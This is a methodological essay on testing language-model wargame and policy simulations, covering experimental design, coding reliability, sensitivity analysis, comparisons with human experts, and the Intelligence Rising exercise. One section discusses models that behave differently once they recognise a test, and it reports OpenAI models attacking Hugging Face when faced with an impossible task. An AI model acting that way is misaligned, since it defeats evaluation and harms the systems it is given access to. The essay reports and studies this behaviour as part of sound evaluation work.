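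League and Dawson ran a border dispute in three versions. In the first two, the players set their own agendas and went no further than nuclear demonstrations, even though one state, Red, had new tactical nuclear weapons in the second. The players used nuclear weapons only in the third version, when Red had an explicit objective to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the objectives in a game rather than the disposition of the models. They contrast this with Payne, who attributes it to the models, and with Panda and Reddie, who point to the strategic literature in the training text. They admit that their few runs can't decide between these explanations. Suppose there were three runs per version, with nuclear use in all three runs of the last version and none of the second. If the version made no difference, a split at least this uneven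 would still occur one time in ten. It is also unclear from the essay whether Red kept its new weapons in the third version. If it did, the objective may have mattered only in combination with those weapons.

Their proposed experiment would vary the menu and the goals separately. With 100 runs of each combination, the shares of runs with nuclear use might look like this (the figures are invented):

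| | Players set their own goals | The game gives them a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 5% | 45% |
| Menu | 15% | 90% |

In this example, giving the players a goal raises nuclear use by 40 percentage points with free text and by 75 with a menu. The 35-point difference between these effects is an interaction, with a 95 per cent interval of about 21 to 49 points at 100 runs per combination. If League and Dawson's explanation is right, the shares in the right-hand column should be high, whereas all four shares should be high if the model escalates whatever the game looks like.

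The experiment could not distinguish Payne's explanation from Panda and Reddie's, because a model's disposition comes largely from its training. Telling them apart would require models trained on different text. The experiment would also need more than one goal, because an order to resolve a dispute on one's own terms is itself aggressive, and a player that escalates may just be following it, like the hawk in Snow Globe. A third column, in which players must keep the territory without a war, would show whether escalation depends on having any goal or on having this one.

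### When the role outweighs the payoff

*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) reports an experiment of this form on environmental policy. Language models played an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen, each with two possible actions. The industrialist could pollute or produce cleanly, for example, and the government could regulate or not. The four conditions varied whether the players received a persona describing their motives, and whether they saw a table of payoffs for all 16 combinations of actions or had to infer the payoffs from the story. Each of four small open models played 53 scenarios five times per condition, for a total of 4,240 runs.

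The main outcome is whether the four players reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice. The environmentally friendly choices form an equilibrium in 41 scenarios, and the selfish choices do in the other 12, for example when a trade embargo makes polluting production the only profitable option.

In those 12 scenarios, players with personas almost never reached the selfish equilibrium, even when they were shown the payoffs. Removing the personas made no difference if the payoffs stayed hidden. When the players had no personas and could see the payoffs, Qwen-32B reached the equilibrium in 90 per cent of runs and the smaller Qwen-7B in 65 per cent. Llama-8B and Mistral-7B never reached it under any condition.

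For Qwen, changing one thing at a time would therefore have suggested that neither personas nor visible payoffs mattered. League and Dawson's three versions have the same weakness, because they add one change after another instead of testing every combination. In the inspection study, role descriptions could also hide the effect of inspections. A minister described as a defender of international law may keep the agreement whether or not inspectors can catch a violation. The researchers should run the comparison with and without such descriptions before concluding that inspections don't matter.

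Each condition has 60 runs per model, five in each of the 12 scenarios. The statistical tests treat these runs as independent even though groups of five share a scenario. The effect for Qwen-32B is large enough to hold despite this, because its 54 successful runs must come from at least 11 scenarios. Rates of zero are harder to interpret. If each player independently made the selfish choice half the time, all four would do so in only 6 per cent of runs. The rate could therefore be near zero even if many individual players followed their payoffs.

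The Qwen models may not simply follow payoffs once their personas are removed. In the other 41 scenarios, showing the payoffs to Qwen-32B without personas reduced the share of runs in which it reached an equilibrium from 96 to 17 per cent. The payoffs were shown as a table of 64 numbers, which Manoranjan and Gaikwad acknowledge may be more than such models can process. They also tried seven wordings of the personas without changing the payoffs, and found an average of more than two distinct outcomes per scenario.

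### Using the record of a run

The records of individual runs can help explain how an effect came about. In the inspection study, the program's private ledger records when a state hid a data centre and who discovered it. If inspections work by deterrence, states should hide fewer data centres when there are inspectors. If states hide just as many but inspectors find them sooner, the agreement may survive because the other states can respond before a company exceeds the cap for two turns. If the agreement survives more often but hiding and discovery don't change, that would suggest the players responded to the wording of the briefing.

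The models' stated reasons are weaker evidence. Payne had the models write their assessments before they chose, so the text could have influenced the choice. He found some signs that it did, but GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately and still held back. League and Dawson warn that models can misreport their reasoning. Researchers can use such explanations to form a hypothesis, then change the factor the model cites and see whether its behaviour changes.

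### Swapping the referee

A simulation's outcomes can be caused by the referee rather than the players. In the games run by Rivera and colleagues, the referee was always GPT-3.5. It summarised the consequences of each day's actions, and its summaries went into the players' next prompts. Rivera and colleagues chose it to save money and did not expect the choice to affect the results much. But as a player, GPT-3.5 had the highest average escalation score in the scenario without a crisis. Its summaries might have made the world sound more dangerous to every other model. A few runs with a different referee would have tested this.

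One check is to have a second referee rule on the recorded actions from earlier runs, as Epstein did with his dice rolls held fixed. This shows how often the rulings differ, but not how a different ruling would have changed later turns. To find that out, researchers also need new runs under each referee, with and without the governance condition.

Suppose that in a free-text version of the inspection study, the agreement survives in 60 per cent of runs with inspectors and 50 per cent without. A second referee, stricter about violations, gives 45 and 35 per cent. The survival rates depend on the referee, but the benefit of inspections is ten percentage points either way. If the second referee had given 45 and 44 per cent, most of the apparent benefit would have come from the first referee's rulings. The inspection study itself uses a program as referee, so the equivalent check is to change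 the program's rules, such as the 0.05 chance that satellites expose a hidden data centre.

### Checking the outcome coding

A coder who knows which runs had inspectors may treat ambiguous cases differently. Suppose 12 per cent of records are ambiguous, and the coder codes the agreement as "in force" in 70 per cent of them when there were inspectors and 40 per cent when there were none. That adds 0.12 × 30, or 3.6 percentage points, to the apparent benefit of inspections. Blind coding prevents this by hiding the condition from the coder, which means someone has to remove every mention of inspectors from the record or show the coder only the final state of the agreement.

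Random mistakes make a real difference look smaller. If coders record 10 per cent of surviving agreements as failed and 10 per cent of failed ones as surviving, a true difference of ten percentage points in survival rates shrinks to 10 × (1 − 0.1 − 0.1), or eight.

Having two people code the same records independently shows how clear the coding rule is. Suppose they code 200 records. Both enter "yes" for 110 and "no" for 50, and they disagree on 40. They agree on 80 per cent, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Each coder enters "yes" for 65 per cent of the records, so two people guessing at those rates would agree on 0.65² + 0.35², or 54.5 per cent. Cohen's kappa, named after the statistician Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

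kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.545) ÷ 0.455, or 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Many researchers would consider 0.56 too low and rewrite the rule for the cases that caused disagreement. Correcting for chance matters most when an outcome is rare. If two coders each enter "nuclear use" for a random 5 per cent of records, they will agree on about 90 per cent of all records, but their kappa will be around zero.

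Two language models may agree because they make the same mistakes, so a high kappa between them doesn't show that their coding is accurate. People should also code a random sample of the records, including some from each condition.

Careful coding doesn't settle which outcome to measure, and that choice can change which model looks safer. In the scenario without a crisis, Rivera and colleagues' escalation score averaged 9.8 for GPT-4 and 4.4 for Llama-2-Chat. But GPT-4 looks safer by the count of violent actions, since it took no violent or nuclear actions there and Llama-2-Chat took some of both. The score adds up points for every action, including posturing, and GPT-4 took about three times as many actions.

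Small changes of definition also affect the figures behind Payne's finding that nuclear weapons rarely made an opponent back down. His paper gives the rate at which opponents de-escalated after tactical nuclear use as 18 per cent in one place and 14 per cent in another. His online summary gives 25 per cent, which is the paper's figure for all nuclear-level actions, including threats. The finding holds with any of these figures. The inspection researchers could test their own finding in the same way, by counting the agreement as broken after one turn above the cap, or only after three, and recalculating the benefit of inspections.

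### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a result changes when the assumptions behind it change. The simplest version changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others at their usual values. It is easy to explain, but it can miss the effects of changing several assumptions together, as the Qwen results show. A global analysis varies all the assumptions together and divides the variance in the outcome among them.

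For example, if we treat near-zero rates as zero, the Qwen-32B results in the 12 selfish scenarios are 0, 0, 0 and 90 per cent across the four conditions. Their average is 22.5, and their variance is (3 × 22.5² + 67.5²) ÷ 4, or about 1,519. The average is 0 with personas and 45 without, so personas alone account for a variance of 22.5², or about 506, which is a third of the total. Visible payoffs alone account for another third, and the interaction between personas and visible payoffs accounts for the rest.

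In the inspection study, the researchers can fit a statistical model that predicts the difference inspectors make in each scenario from the head start, the level of trust, the chance of discovery, the gain from cheating and the penalty. Twenty scenarios are too few to estimate these five effects and their ten pairwise interactions, which is another reason to use 200 scenarios with five runs in each arm. The share of variance due to each factor, like the average benefit of inspectors, depends on the ranges chosen for the factors.

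### Finding the conditions under which a policy fails

A negotiator may want to know when inspections fail, rather than how much of the variance each factor explains. Scenario discovery searches a large set of simulated scenarios for simple regions, defined by ranges of a few factors, where most of the failures occur.

Suppose the researchers run 200 scenarios that include inspectors five times each, count a scenario as a failure if the agreement collapses in at least three runs, and find 80 failures. The search starts with the full range of every factor and repeatedly cuts a thin slice off one end of one range, each time choosing the cut that leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining scenarios. It might end with a region where inspectors have less than a 0.34 chance per turn of finding a hidden data centre, and such a centre adds more than 35 per cent of the cap. Of the 60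 scenarios in this region, 48 are failures.

Coverage is the share of all failures that lie inside the region, here 48 ÷ 80, or 60 per cent. Density is the share of scenarios inside the region that are failures, here 48 ÷ 60, or 80 per cent. Cutting further usually raises density and lowers coverage, as these invented figures show:

| Region | Scenarios | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
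| Narrow | 25 | 24 | 30% | 96% |
| Medium | 60 | 48 | 60% | 80% |
| Wide | 110 | 70 | 88% | 64% |
| Everything | 200 | 80 | 100% | 40% |

The best region depends on how it will be used. A negotiator looking for a clear example of failure would choose the narrow one, while someone listing warning signs would prefer the wide one, despite its false alarms. The medium region leaves out 32 failures, so a negotiator should not assume that inspections are safe everywhere outside it. A second search, among the remaining 140 scenarios, may find a different route to failure, such as low trust combined with a long head start.

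The definition of failure adds some noise. An agreement that collapses in 40 per cent of runs in the long term has about a 32 per cent chance of collapsing in at least three of five runs. Scenarios near the threshold can therefore be classed as failures or not by chance, which blurs the edges of the region. The researchers can run those scenarios more times, or move the threshold and check whether the search finds roughly the same region.

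### False findings from searching

Researchers who search enough regions will find a dense one even when none of the factors matters. Suppose they divide each of the five factors into low, medium and high, and examine every combination of three factors. There are ten ways to choose three factors and 27 regions for each choice, so they examine 270 regions with about seven scenarios each. If 40 per cent of scenarios fail regardless of the factors, a region of seven has a 1.9 per cent chance of containing at least six failures. About five of the 270 regions will therefore have a density of 86 per cent or more by luck, and the researchers could mistake any of them for an explanation of why inspections fail.

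Researchers can catch most of these mistakes by holding out some scenarios. Before the search, they set aside a random 60 of the 200 scenarios and look for regions only in the other 140. They then check the chosen region once against the 60. The medium region should contain about 18 of them. If 14 of those 18 are failures, chance is a poor explanation, because at a failure rate of 40 per cent, 14 or more would fail only about once in 800 tries. If a region's high failure rate was due to luck, the rate among its held-out scenarios would usually be around 40 per cent. A region that holds only seven of the 200 scenarios would contain about two held-out ones, too few for a test, so the researchers should generate thirty new scenarios inside it and run those.

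Each set of held-out scenarios can be used for this check only once. If the researchers adjust the region after seeing the results and test it again on the same scenarios, those scenarios have become part of the search. The researchers can also hold out some wordings of the briefing, or a second language model, to check that the region doesn't depend on a particular wording or model.

Picking out the scenario with the largest difference causes the same problem. With 50 runs in each arm, the difference in each scenario has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points from chance alone. If inspections had no effect in any of the 20 scenarios, the largest of the 20 differences would still average about 15 points in favour of inspections. Anyone who presented that scenario as the one where inspections work best would be mistaking chance for an effect.

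Researchers who test several outcomes can correct for the number of tests. The simplest method, Bonferroni's correction, divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests. Manoranjan and Gaikwad use Holm's method, which is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. Suppose four outcomes have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.20. The thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first two outcomes pass and the third fails. Under Bonferroni's correction, only the first would pass. With either correction, researchers have to count every test they ran, including those they left out of the report.

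No formula can correct for patterns that someone notices while reading the transcripts. Payne recorded 90 pieces of data per turn and compared the games with several theories of international relations. He concluded that high mutual credibility sped up conflict instead of deterring it. He based this mainly on the game in which Claude played itself, where both sides found each other credible and the game ended after seven turns. But both sides also had high credibility when GPT-5.2 played itself, and that game lasted all 40 turns. Payne acknowledges that 21 games can't establish all of his findings with statistical confidence. The idea about credibility is worth testing in new games, with the prediction written down before they start.

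## Comparing simulated players with people and real events

Even if inspectors clearly kept more simulated agreements in force, people playing the same game might ignore the inspectors, and real governments might behave differently from both the simulated and human players. A result has external validity if it also holds for people or institutions outside the simulation. The inspection researchers need to compare their runs with evidence from human players or real events to find out whether their result does.

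### What each kind of comparison can support

Some comparisons are much easier for a bad simulation to pass than others. The table starts with the easiest.

| Comparison | What researchers can claim if the simulation passes |
|---|---|
| Experts find the transcripts believable | The game has no obvious errors and can help with teaching or generating ideas |
| The simulation reproduces a well-known pattern, such as arms races between distrustful states | Its assumptions are enough to produce the pattern, though others might be too |
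| People and simulated players choose the same actions equally often in the same game | Simulated frequencies can stand in for those of similar people in that game |
| A change to the game has the same effect on people and simulated players | The simulated effect of that change can stand in for its effect on similar people |
| The simulation predicts how people play new scenarios that nobody used to adjust it | Researchers can estimate effects in similar scenarios that people have not played |
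| The simulation predicts real decisions that the model cannot have read about, and beats a simple rule | Researchers can make cautious forecasts of decisions of the same kind |

The order is only approximate, and the right comparison depends on the claim. The inspection study estimates the effect of inspectors. Suppose the agreement survives in 60 per cent of simulated runs with inspectors and 50 per cent without, while human players keep it in 45 and 35 per cent of games respectively. The model overestimates how often agreements survive but correctly estimates that inspectors raise the survival rate by 10 percentage points. If people instead kept the agreement in 60 per cent of games with or without inspectors, the model would match them in the games with inspectors but wrongly predict that inspectors help.

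Simulated players can also match people's average behaviour but vary less from one another. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a review in which most studies that measured variation among simulated agents found less of it than among people. The title of Pham and colleagues' paper on the AI race game, *Humans Are More Diverse*, suggests the same. Suppose half of all human players never cheat on a treaty and the other half cheat with probability 0.2 per turn, while every simulated player cheats with probability 0.1. People and simulated players would cheat equally often in the first turn. But over eight turns, two states played by people would both stay honest in 34 per cent of games, compared with 19 per cent for two simulated states.

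In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed 35 studies in which language-model agents interact to reproduce human social behaviour. They found that the studies often relied on plausibility, or on measures only loosely connected to the mechanism being studied. *GPS-Bench* cites the review as finding that 15 of the 35 relied on plausibility alone. Some studies used human or machine judges, others compared their results with well-known social patterns, similar models or human data, and others tested only whether the simulation was internally consistent. A preprint of the review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), drew the stronger conclusion that even the most rigorous validation was inadequate. One person coded all the studies, so nobody measured how often a second reader would have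 disagreed.

Believability is an especially poor test for policy games. The review describes a simulation of geopolitical conflict in which experts judged whether each country's military decisions fitted its profile. An expert can spot a decision that makes no sense for a country, but several very different decisions may make sense. Language models are also good at writing convincing justifications for whatever they choose.

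Larooij and Törnberg propose a minimum standard. The comparison must concern the outcome or mechanism that the simulation is meant to inform and use human data or a pre-registered experimental benchmark, and the result must hold over several runs. The inspection study has more than enough runs, but it has no human data yet, so it fails the standard however many runs the researchers add.

### National-security experts and language models in a Taiwan crisis

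In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same wargame to experts and language models. It is set in 2026 near Taiwan, where Chinese militia boats are harassing an American aircraft carrier and its escorts. The players act as deputies to senior American officials and advise the president, whose priorities are, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

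In the first move, each team recommends rules for using a new AI-enabled defence system. Some teams read in their briefing that the system assesses threats correctly 70 to 85 per cent of the time, and others read 95 to 99 per cent. The briefing also varies how well the crew has trained. In the second move, the president has used the system regardless of the team's advice, and it has mistakenly killed Chinese militia members. China then either tries to take control of the waters around Taiwan or calls for calm, and the team chooses a response. Across both moves, teams can select any of 21 actions.

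In the simulations, a single model wrote a whole team's discussion and then its decision. Lamparth and colleagues created ten teams of six players and ran each under all eight combinations of the three treatments, for a total of 80 simulated games per version of the setup. They published the study twice, with somewhat different results. The conference version of *Human vs. Machine* has 107 experts, and the expanded version has 214.

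| | Conference version | Expanded version |
|---|---|---|
| Human players | 107 experts in 21 teams | 214 experts in 48 teams |
| Actions, out of 21, that a model chose about as often as people | GPT-3.5: 13, GPT-4: 8 | GPT-3.5: 16, GPT-4: 10, GPT-4o: 9 |
| Who responded to the weapon's accuracy | Both models, but not clearly people | Nobody |
| Who responded to the crew's training | Nobody | GPT-3.5 only |
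| Who responded to China's behaviour | People and both models | People and all three models |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers counted an action as a match if they found no statistically significant difference in how often people and the model chose it. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, the margin of error on that difference is 18 percentage points for an action that both choose about half the time, so the two rates could differ considerably and still count as a match. The effects of the treatments are even harder to assess, because each version of a treatment went to about 24 human teams, which gives a margin of about 28 points for its effect on people. People may have responded to the weapon's accuracy without the study detecting it.

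The differences were larger for some of the most important actions. In the expanded version, all three models chose "Hold fire unless fired upon" more often than people did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let the AI system select targets while a human decided whether to fire. After the accident, all three models chose to increase arms production more often than people did. The models also differed from each other. GPT-3.5 chose to fire at Chinese vessels 23 percentage points more often than GPT-4, and chose to activate the civilian reserve or the draft 52 percentage points more often.

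GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels 17 percentage points more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation. This may be because the order to protect American lives came first. A researcher who tested only whether the model responded to the priorities would have missed that the response was dangerous.

### Simulated discussions and player backgrounds

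The length of the simulated discussion also changed the results. Lamparth and colleagues compared models that stated a decision immediately with models that first wrote a dialogue, in instalments of about 350 words. Dialogue made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more aggressive, which brought them closer to the human teams, but it tended to make GPT-4o more aggressive than the human teams. It also led all three models to select more actions, which moved them further from the human teams. A researcher could therefore make the simulation look better or worse by choosing whether to report aggressiveness or the number of actions.

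The measure of aggressiveness is debatable because it counts "Preserve Status Quo/Deter" as aggressive, and Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that the classification is subjective. They also chose the dialogue length, about 1,050 words per move, after seeing how length affected the results. The same human data had already influenced the setup, so the final comparison is not a fully independent test.

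The simulated discussions didn't resemble those of the human teams. Simulated players made short statements, usually spoke once and rarely disagreed, a pattern the researchers call "farcical harmony". Telling the models that players had to reach agreement through discussion made no difference. GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote better discussions than GPT-3.5, but the decisions of GPT-4o's players matched people's on fewer actions than those of the other models.

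The models hardly responded to the players' backgrounds. Changing the ages, genders and professions of a simulated team had no statistically significant effect on any action, and neither did describing every member as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath. Snow Globe's personas had a much larger effect, perhaps because its hawk had an explicit goal, whereas a label such as "pacifist" leaves the model to work out what the player would do. A varied list of ministers in the inspection study therefore doesn't guarantee varied behaviour. Before claiming to have simulated different kinds of government, the researchers should check that changing a minister's description changes some decisions.

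People were also more likely than the models to stay restrained in both moves. Human teams acted aggressively in the second move 94 per cent of the time if they had been aggressive in the first, and 65 per cent if they had tried to de-escalate. The figures were 99 and 73 per cent for GPT-4, and 100 and 86 per cent for GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's second move depended less on its first.

All three models are old, so these results can't show how the models of 2025 and 2026 compare with people. Payne's nuclear-crisis games used newer models but had no human players. Lamparth and colleagues have published their code and most of their data, so other researchers could repeat the simulated half of the study cheaply. They would have to consider that newer models may have been trained on the game and its results.

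### Predicting real policy decisions

*GPS-Bench* compares simulations with the public record instead of human players. For each policy, it compiles the provisions, the dated events that led up to the decision, and what the actors had said and done, using sources such as voting records, lobbying disclosures and company filings. The model receives only information from before the decision, in summaries that omit words such as "vetoed". The benchmark then scores the model's predictions against later events. It covers 1,233 policy instruments, with test cases from 2024 onwards.

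The benchmark scores three predictions: whether a proposal passes, which of 34 kinds of actor it affects, and whether each affected actor gains or loses. Because every method works from the same record, *GPS-Bench* can test whether simulating the actors separately improves on asking one model about all of them. For gains and losses, it did not:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| One model call that considers all actors together | 0.77 |
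| A separate agent for each actor, with no contact | 0.65 |
| Separate agents that see each other's answers and revise once | 0.64 |
| Separate agents that exchange messages for three rounds | 0.70 |

The score is an average that weights gains and losses equally. Perfect predictions would score 1, and always predicting the more common answer would score 0.39. Separating the actors removes useful context, because a rule that hurts a technology company may help its rivals or its regulator. Separate agents also claimed too often that a policy affected them. A typical policy affects around five of the 34 kinds of actor, and nothing keeps the total that low when each agent considers only its own interests.

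More discussion did not reliably help. In a separate test on 20 bills, agents using any of three forms of communication did no better than agents that never communicated, even after 20 rounds. In a simulation of the 2022 American controls on chip exports to China, ten actors exchanged 270 arguments and none changed its position. Further training on past cases raised a small model's score from 0.60 to 0.72, but on a different set of test cases, so this result can't be compared directly with the 0.77.

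Predictions of what actors do were much worse than predictions of what happens to them. *GPS-Bench* had models predict actors' public actions in 2,466 cases. In about half of these, the actor took no public action. When given the actors' track records, Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.24, compared with 0.12 for always predicting compliance. It predicted inaction in only 1 per cent of the cases where the actor took no public action. In an inspection game, a model with this tendency would have every state act each turn and could produce crises where real governments would not have acted.

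Simple rules can predict almost as well as a model. A model given the text of a proposal and the events before it predicted passage with a balanced accuracy of 0.89, which is the average of its accuracy on proposals that passed and on those that failed. A rule using only the proposal's jurisdiction scored 0.86. The inspection researchers need a similar benchmark for any historical test, such as a rule that every agreement survives its first four years.

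Unlike a single prediction, the simulations produced proposals and coalitions that an analyst can read, but these can be believable and wrong. In one case, simulated versions of NVIDIA and Microsoft each proposed working with the other on an American programme that gives researchers computing power. Both companies did contribute to the programme, but the record contains parallel commitments by six firms and no bilateral deal. The agents' instructions also had a large effect on which coalitions formed. In the chip-export simulation, none of 77 coalitions included both an American and a Chinese actor. When the researchers told each agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 did. A study of treaties could therefore find cooperation or deadlock depending on one sentence in the prompt.

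### When the model has read the outcome

Comparing a simulation with past events shows little if the model already knows what happened. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia, which would have counted as a success if the games had been scored against history. The problem became visible only because the games had departed from the historical record and France still invaded.

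Suppose a model has memorized the outcomes of 60 out of 100 past treaty disputes and has an even chance of predicting each of the other 40 correctly. It will get about 80 right, but on future disputes it will be right only half the time. Repeating the historical test wouldn't reveal this gap, because the same 60 memorized outcomes would raise the score each time.

The same thing can happen with research findings. Larooij and Törnberg point out that language models are trained on scientific literature, so a pattern that seems to emerge from a simulation may come from earlier studies. If simulated states cheat less when inspectors are better, the model may be reproducing ideas about deterrence from its training data. The inspection researchers should therefore be wary of treating agreement with an established theory as independent support for it.

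Choosing events from after a model's stated training cut-off isn't enough to ensure a fair test of forecasting. The main model in *GPS-Bench*, a version of GPT-3.5 with a stated cut-off of September 2021, correctly answered four of six direct questions about outcomes from 2023 or later. Either its training data included later text or some of the outcomes were easy to guess, and in both cases its score overstates how well it can forecast. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got all six right. A small Qwen model got only one right but reproduced later events well in another test, so failing to answer direct questions doesn't prove that a model hasn't learned the outcomes.

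Clean tests are also scarce because failures take time to become official. A bill that goes nowhere may remain pending until the legislature adjourns. *GPS-Bench* found only three clear failures after the cut-off, too few for a proper test, so it stored 68 dated predictions about pending measures that can be scored after the current US Congress ends in January 2027. This is the most convincing kind of test because the outcomes were not yet known when the model made its predictions.

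League and Dawson suggest another approach for wargames. Researchers would start with an exact historical scenario and change more and more facts until the model's output no longer matched history. The inspection researchers could do this with an old dispute over nuclear inspectors. In one version, the inspectors find nothing, and in another, the accused state has a powerful ally. If the dispute ends the same way every time, the model is probably reproducing the recorded history. If the ending changes, the researchers still don't know whether the new ending is realistic, because the altered scenario never happened.

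Invented country names may reduce another distortion, models' bias for or against real countries. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites an evaluation based on United Nations Security Council records in which models generally favoured Western nations and disfavoured Russia. A model with this bias might judge the same undeclared data centre differently depending on which country owns it.

### When the model recognises a test

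A model might keep an agreement in a game it can tell is a test, but recommend breaking a similar agreement when a real ministry asks for advice. Comparing the model with human players in the same game would not reveal this difference, because the comparison only covers how the model behaves in the test.

The Taiwan study provides only a little evidence on this point. Lamparth and colleagues stressed to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the players were merely role-playing, and found no detectable change. But the prompt had already told both models that they were simulating a wargame, and no version presented the crisis as real.

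Cohen cites the 2026 attack by OpenAI models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a sign that models may try to break a system when they face an impossible task. A model can do this without knowing that it is being tested. Even then, a player that looks for weaknesses in the game's software is no longer acting as a minister, so its moves provide little evidence about treaties.

The inspection researchers could write two sets of prompts with the same facts and options, one that openly describes a research game and another that reads like a request from a ministry. If the model recommends hiding a data centre in 10 per cent of the game prompts and 25 per cent of the ministry prompts, the game understates the risk of relying on the model's advice. Similar rates would be reassuring but inconclusive, since the model might have recognised both as tests. The researchers can also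 ask someone unfamiliar with the study to point out anything in the prompts that looks artificial.

### Correcting simulated runs with a small human sample

Researchers can use a few human games to correct the results of many simulated ones, but the correction helps only if they also estimate its uncertainty honestly. *llms as behavioral study participants* (2025), a blog post about using models in place of human participants, warns that there is "lots of room for overinterpreting noise".

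Suppose the inspection researchers create 200 scenarios with inspectors and have language models play each one 50 times. The agreement survives in 60 per cent of these 10,000 runs. Human teams then play 40 of the scenarios, chosen at random, once each, and keep the agreement in 18 games, or 45 per cent. In those same 40 scenarios, the simulated survival rate was 62 per cent. The model was therefore 17 points too high on the scenarios that people played, and the researchers subtract this from the overall figure:

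corrected estimate = simulated average over all scenarios + average of (human result − simulated share) over the scenarios people played = 60 − 17 = 43 per cent.

The correction removes the bias, but the simulated runs add little precision. The 40 human games alone give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 30 to 60 per cent. Suppose the model's results are too optimistic by the same amount in every scenario but otherwise accurate. If scenarios differ as much as in the earlier pilot, the corrected interval is about 30 to 56 per cent. The 10,000 simulated runs then improve the estimate as much as 15 more human games would have. They can't improve it further because most of the variation among human games comes from chance within a scenario, which no simulation can predict.

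If the model's survival rates were unrelated to people's, the corrected interval would be about 25 to 61 per cent, wider than with the human games alone. Researchers can guard against this by giving the simulated results less weight when those results correlate weakly with the human ones. In the worst case, the weight falls to zero and the estimate relies entirely on the human games.

Estimating the effect of inspectors takes many more human games. People have to play both with and without inspectors, because the model may be 17 points too high in one condition and 7 points too high in the other. The simulated benefit of ten points would then come entirely from the model's errors. Even with a model that ranks scenarios perfectly, the researchers would need about 550 human games in each condition to estimate the benefit to within five points. A team is unlikely to organise that many day-long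 games. A smaller sample could still reveal a very large error, for example if inspectors made agreements between human players much less stable.

The correction also applies only to cases like those in the human sample. If people played only high-trust scenarios, their games can't be used to correct results for scenarios with bitter rivals. If the provider replaces the model, the old correction may no longer fit. If the human players were students, the corrected figure estimates what students would do.

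### Human players as a standard

Human players are not heads of government, so a model that behaves differently from them might still correctly predict what governments would do. League and Dawson, who want AI players judged against human ones, acknowledge that human players have their own biases. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that the experts in the Taiwan study leaned towards an American perspective.

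This objection is correct but limited. Suppose real governments would keep an inspection agreement in 55 per cent of cases, while human players keep it in 45 per cent and the model keeps it in 60 per cent. The model would then be closer to governments than the human players are, even though its results don't match theirs. But researchers could know this only if they already had good evidence about governments. Without that evidence, the weaknesses of human players are a reason to be more careful about human games, but they don't support simulated ones.

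Experts may also be the better guide for several reasons. Someone who has negotiated a treaty knows which promises a parliament would reject, and can explain after the game why a real minister would have acted differently. Using several experts also averages out some of their individual biases, which running one model repeatedly cannot do. Cohen argues that players bring grudges and personal preferences into a game, as leaders do in real conflicts, but she does not measure how much this matters. Lamparth and colleagues cite research that gives some reason for caution about replacing human players. When the American military made early attempts to do so with computer models, the models played more "rationally" and used nuclear weapons more.

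The gap between players and governments matters more for some claims than for others. If the inspection researchers want to know how a negotiating exercise for diplomats would go, diplomats are the right comparison. To test a claim about ministers, the researchers could ask people who have held similar offices to work through a disguised version of an old arms-control dispute, then compare their choices with the official record. Here too, they would have to check whether the players recognised the dispute, because experts can also repeat history from memory.

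## Judging conclusions drawn from AI governance exercises

Most of the well-known AI governance exercises have human players, so nobody has to ask whether a language model behaves like a person. But researchers have drawn conclusions from these exercises about real AI races and treaties, and some of those conclusions have become policy advice. To judge such a conclusion, a reader needs to know what happened in the exercise, what the researchers inferred from it, and what evidence supports that inference.

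### How Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising grew out of free-form role-play sessions organised by researchers at Oxford and Cambridge. In its structured form, four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. Each team may take two policy actions, which it describes in its own words, and divides its research effort among AI projects. The teams commit to their choices without seeing one another's, and can keep some secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, using dice and each team's budget, soft power, military power and cyber power.

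In the exercise, AI research advances through a technology tree with four levels. The last level is radically transformative AI, meaning systems that change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. New AI products create problems that lower a global stability score if nobody deals with them. When a team deploys radically transformative AI, a dice roll decides whether it is safe.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. When research was public, the companies almost always raced each other. In most games, the governments joined the race by backing companies, and in quite a few, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly, and usually at least one party defected. No team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns,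 although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost all games.

### What the facilitators had to go on

These observations come from Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who helped design the game, ran it, and wrote the paper with Alexander Saeri. The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, recording the main events and rating eleven themes such as espionage and agreements between states. Facilitators did this for 17 of the 43 games. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client.

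Saeri gave each facilitator the forms from that person's own games. The three then answered the research questions alone before grouping their answers in a joint session. Working separately at first made it harder for one person's memories to influence the others. But they had been exchanging lessons for years, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators' reflections aren't independent. The paper's appendix also names only one of the three as facilitator for 33 of the 43 games, so neither of the others could correct that person's memory of those games.

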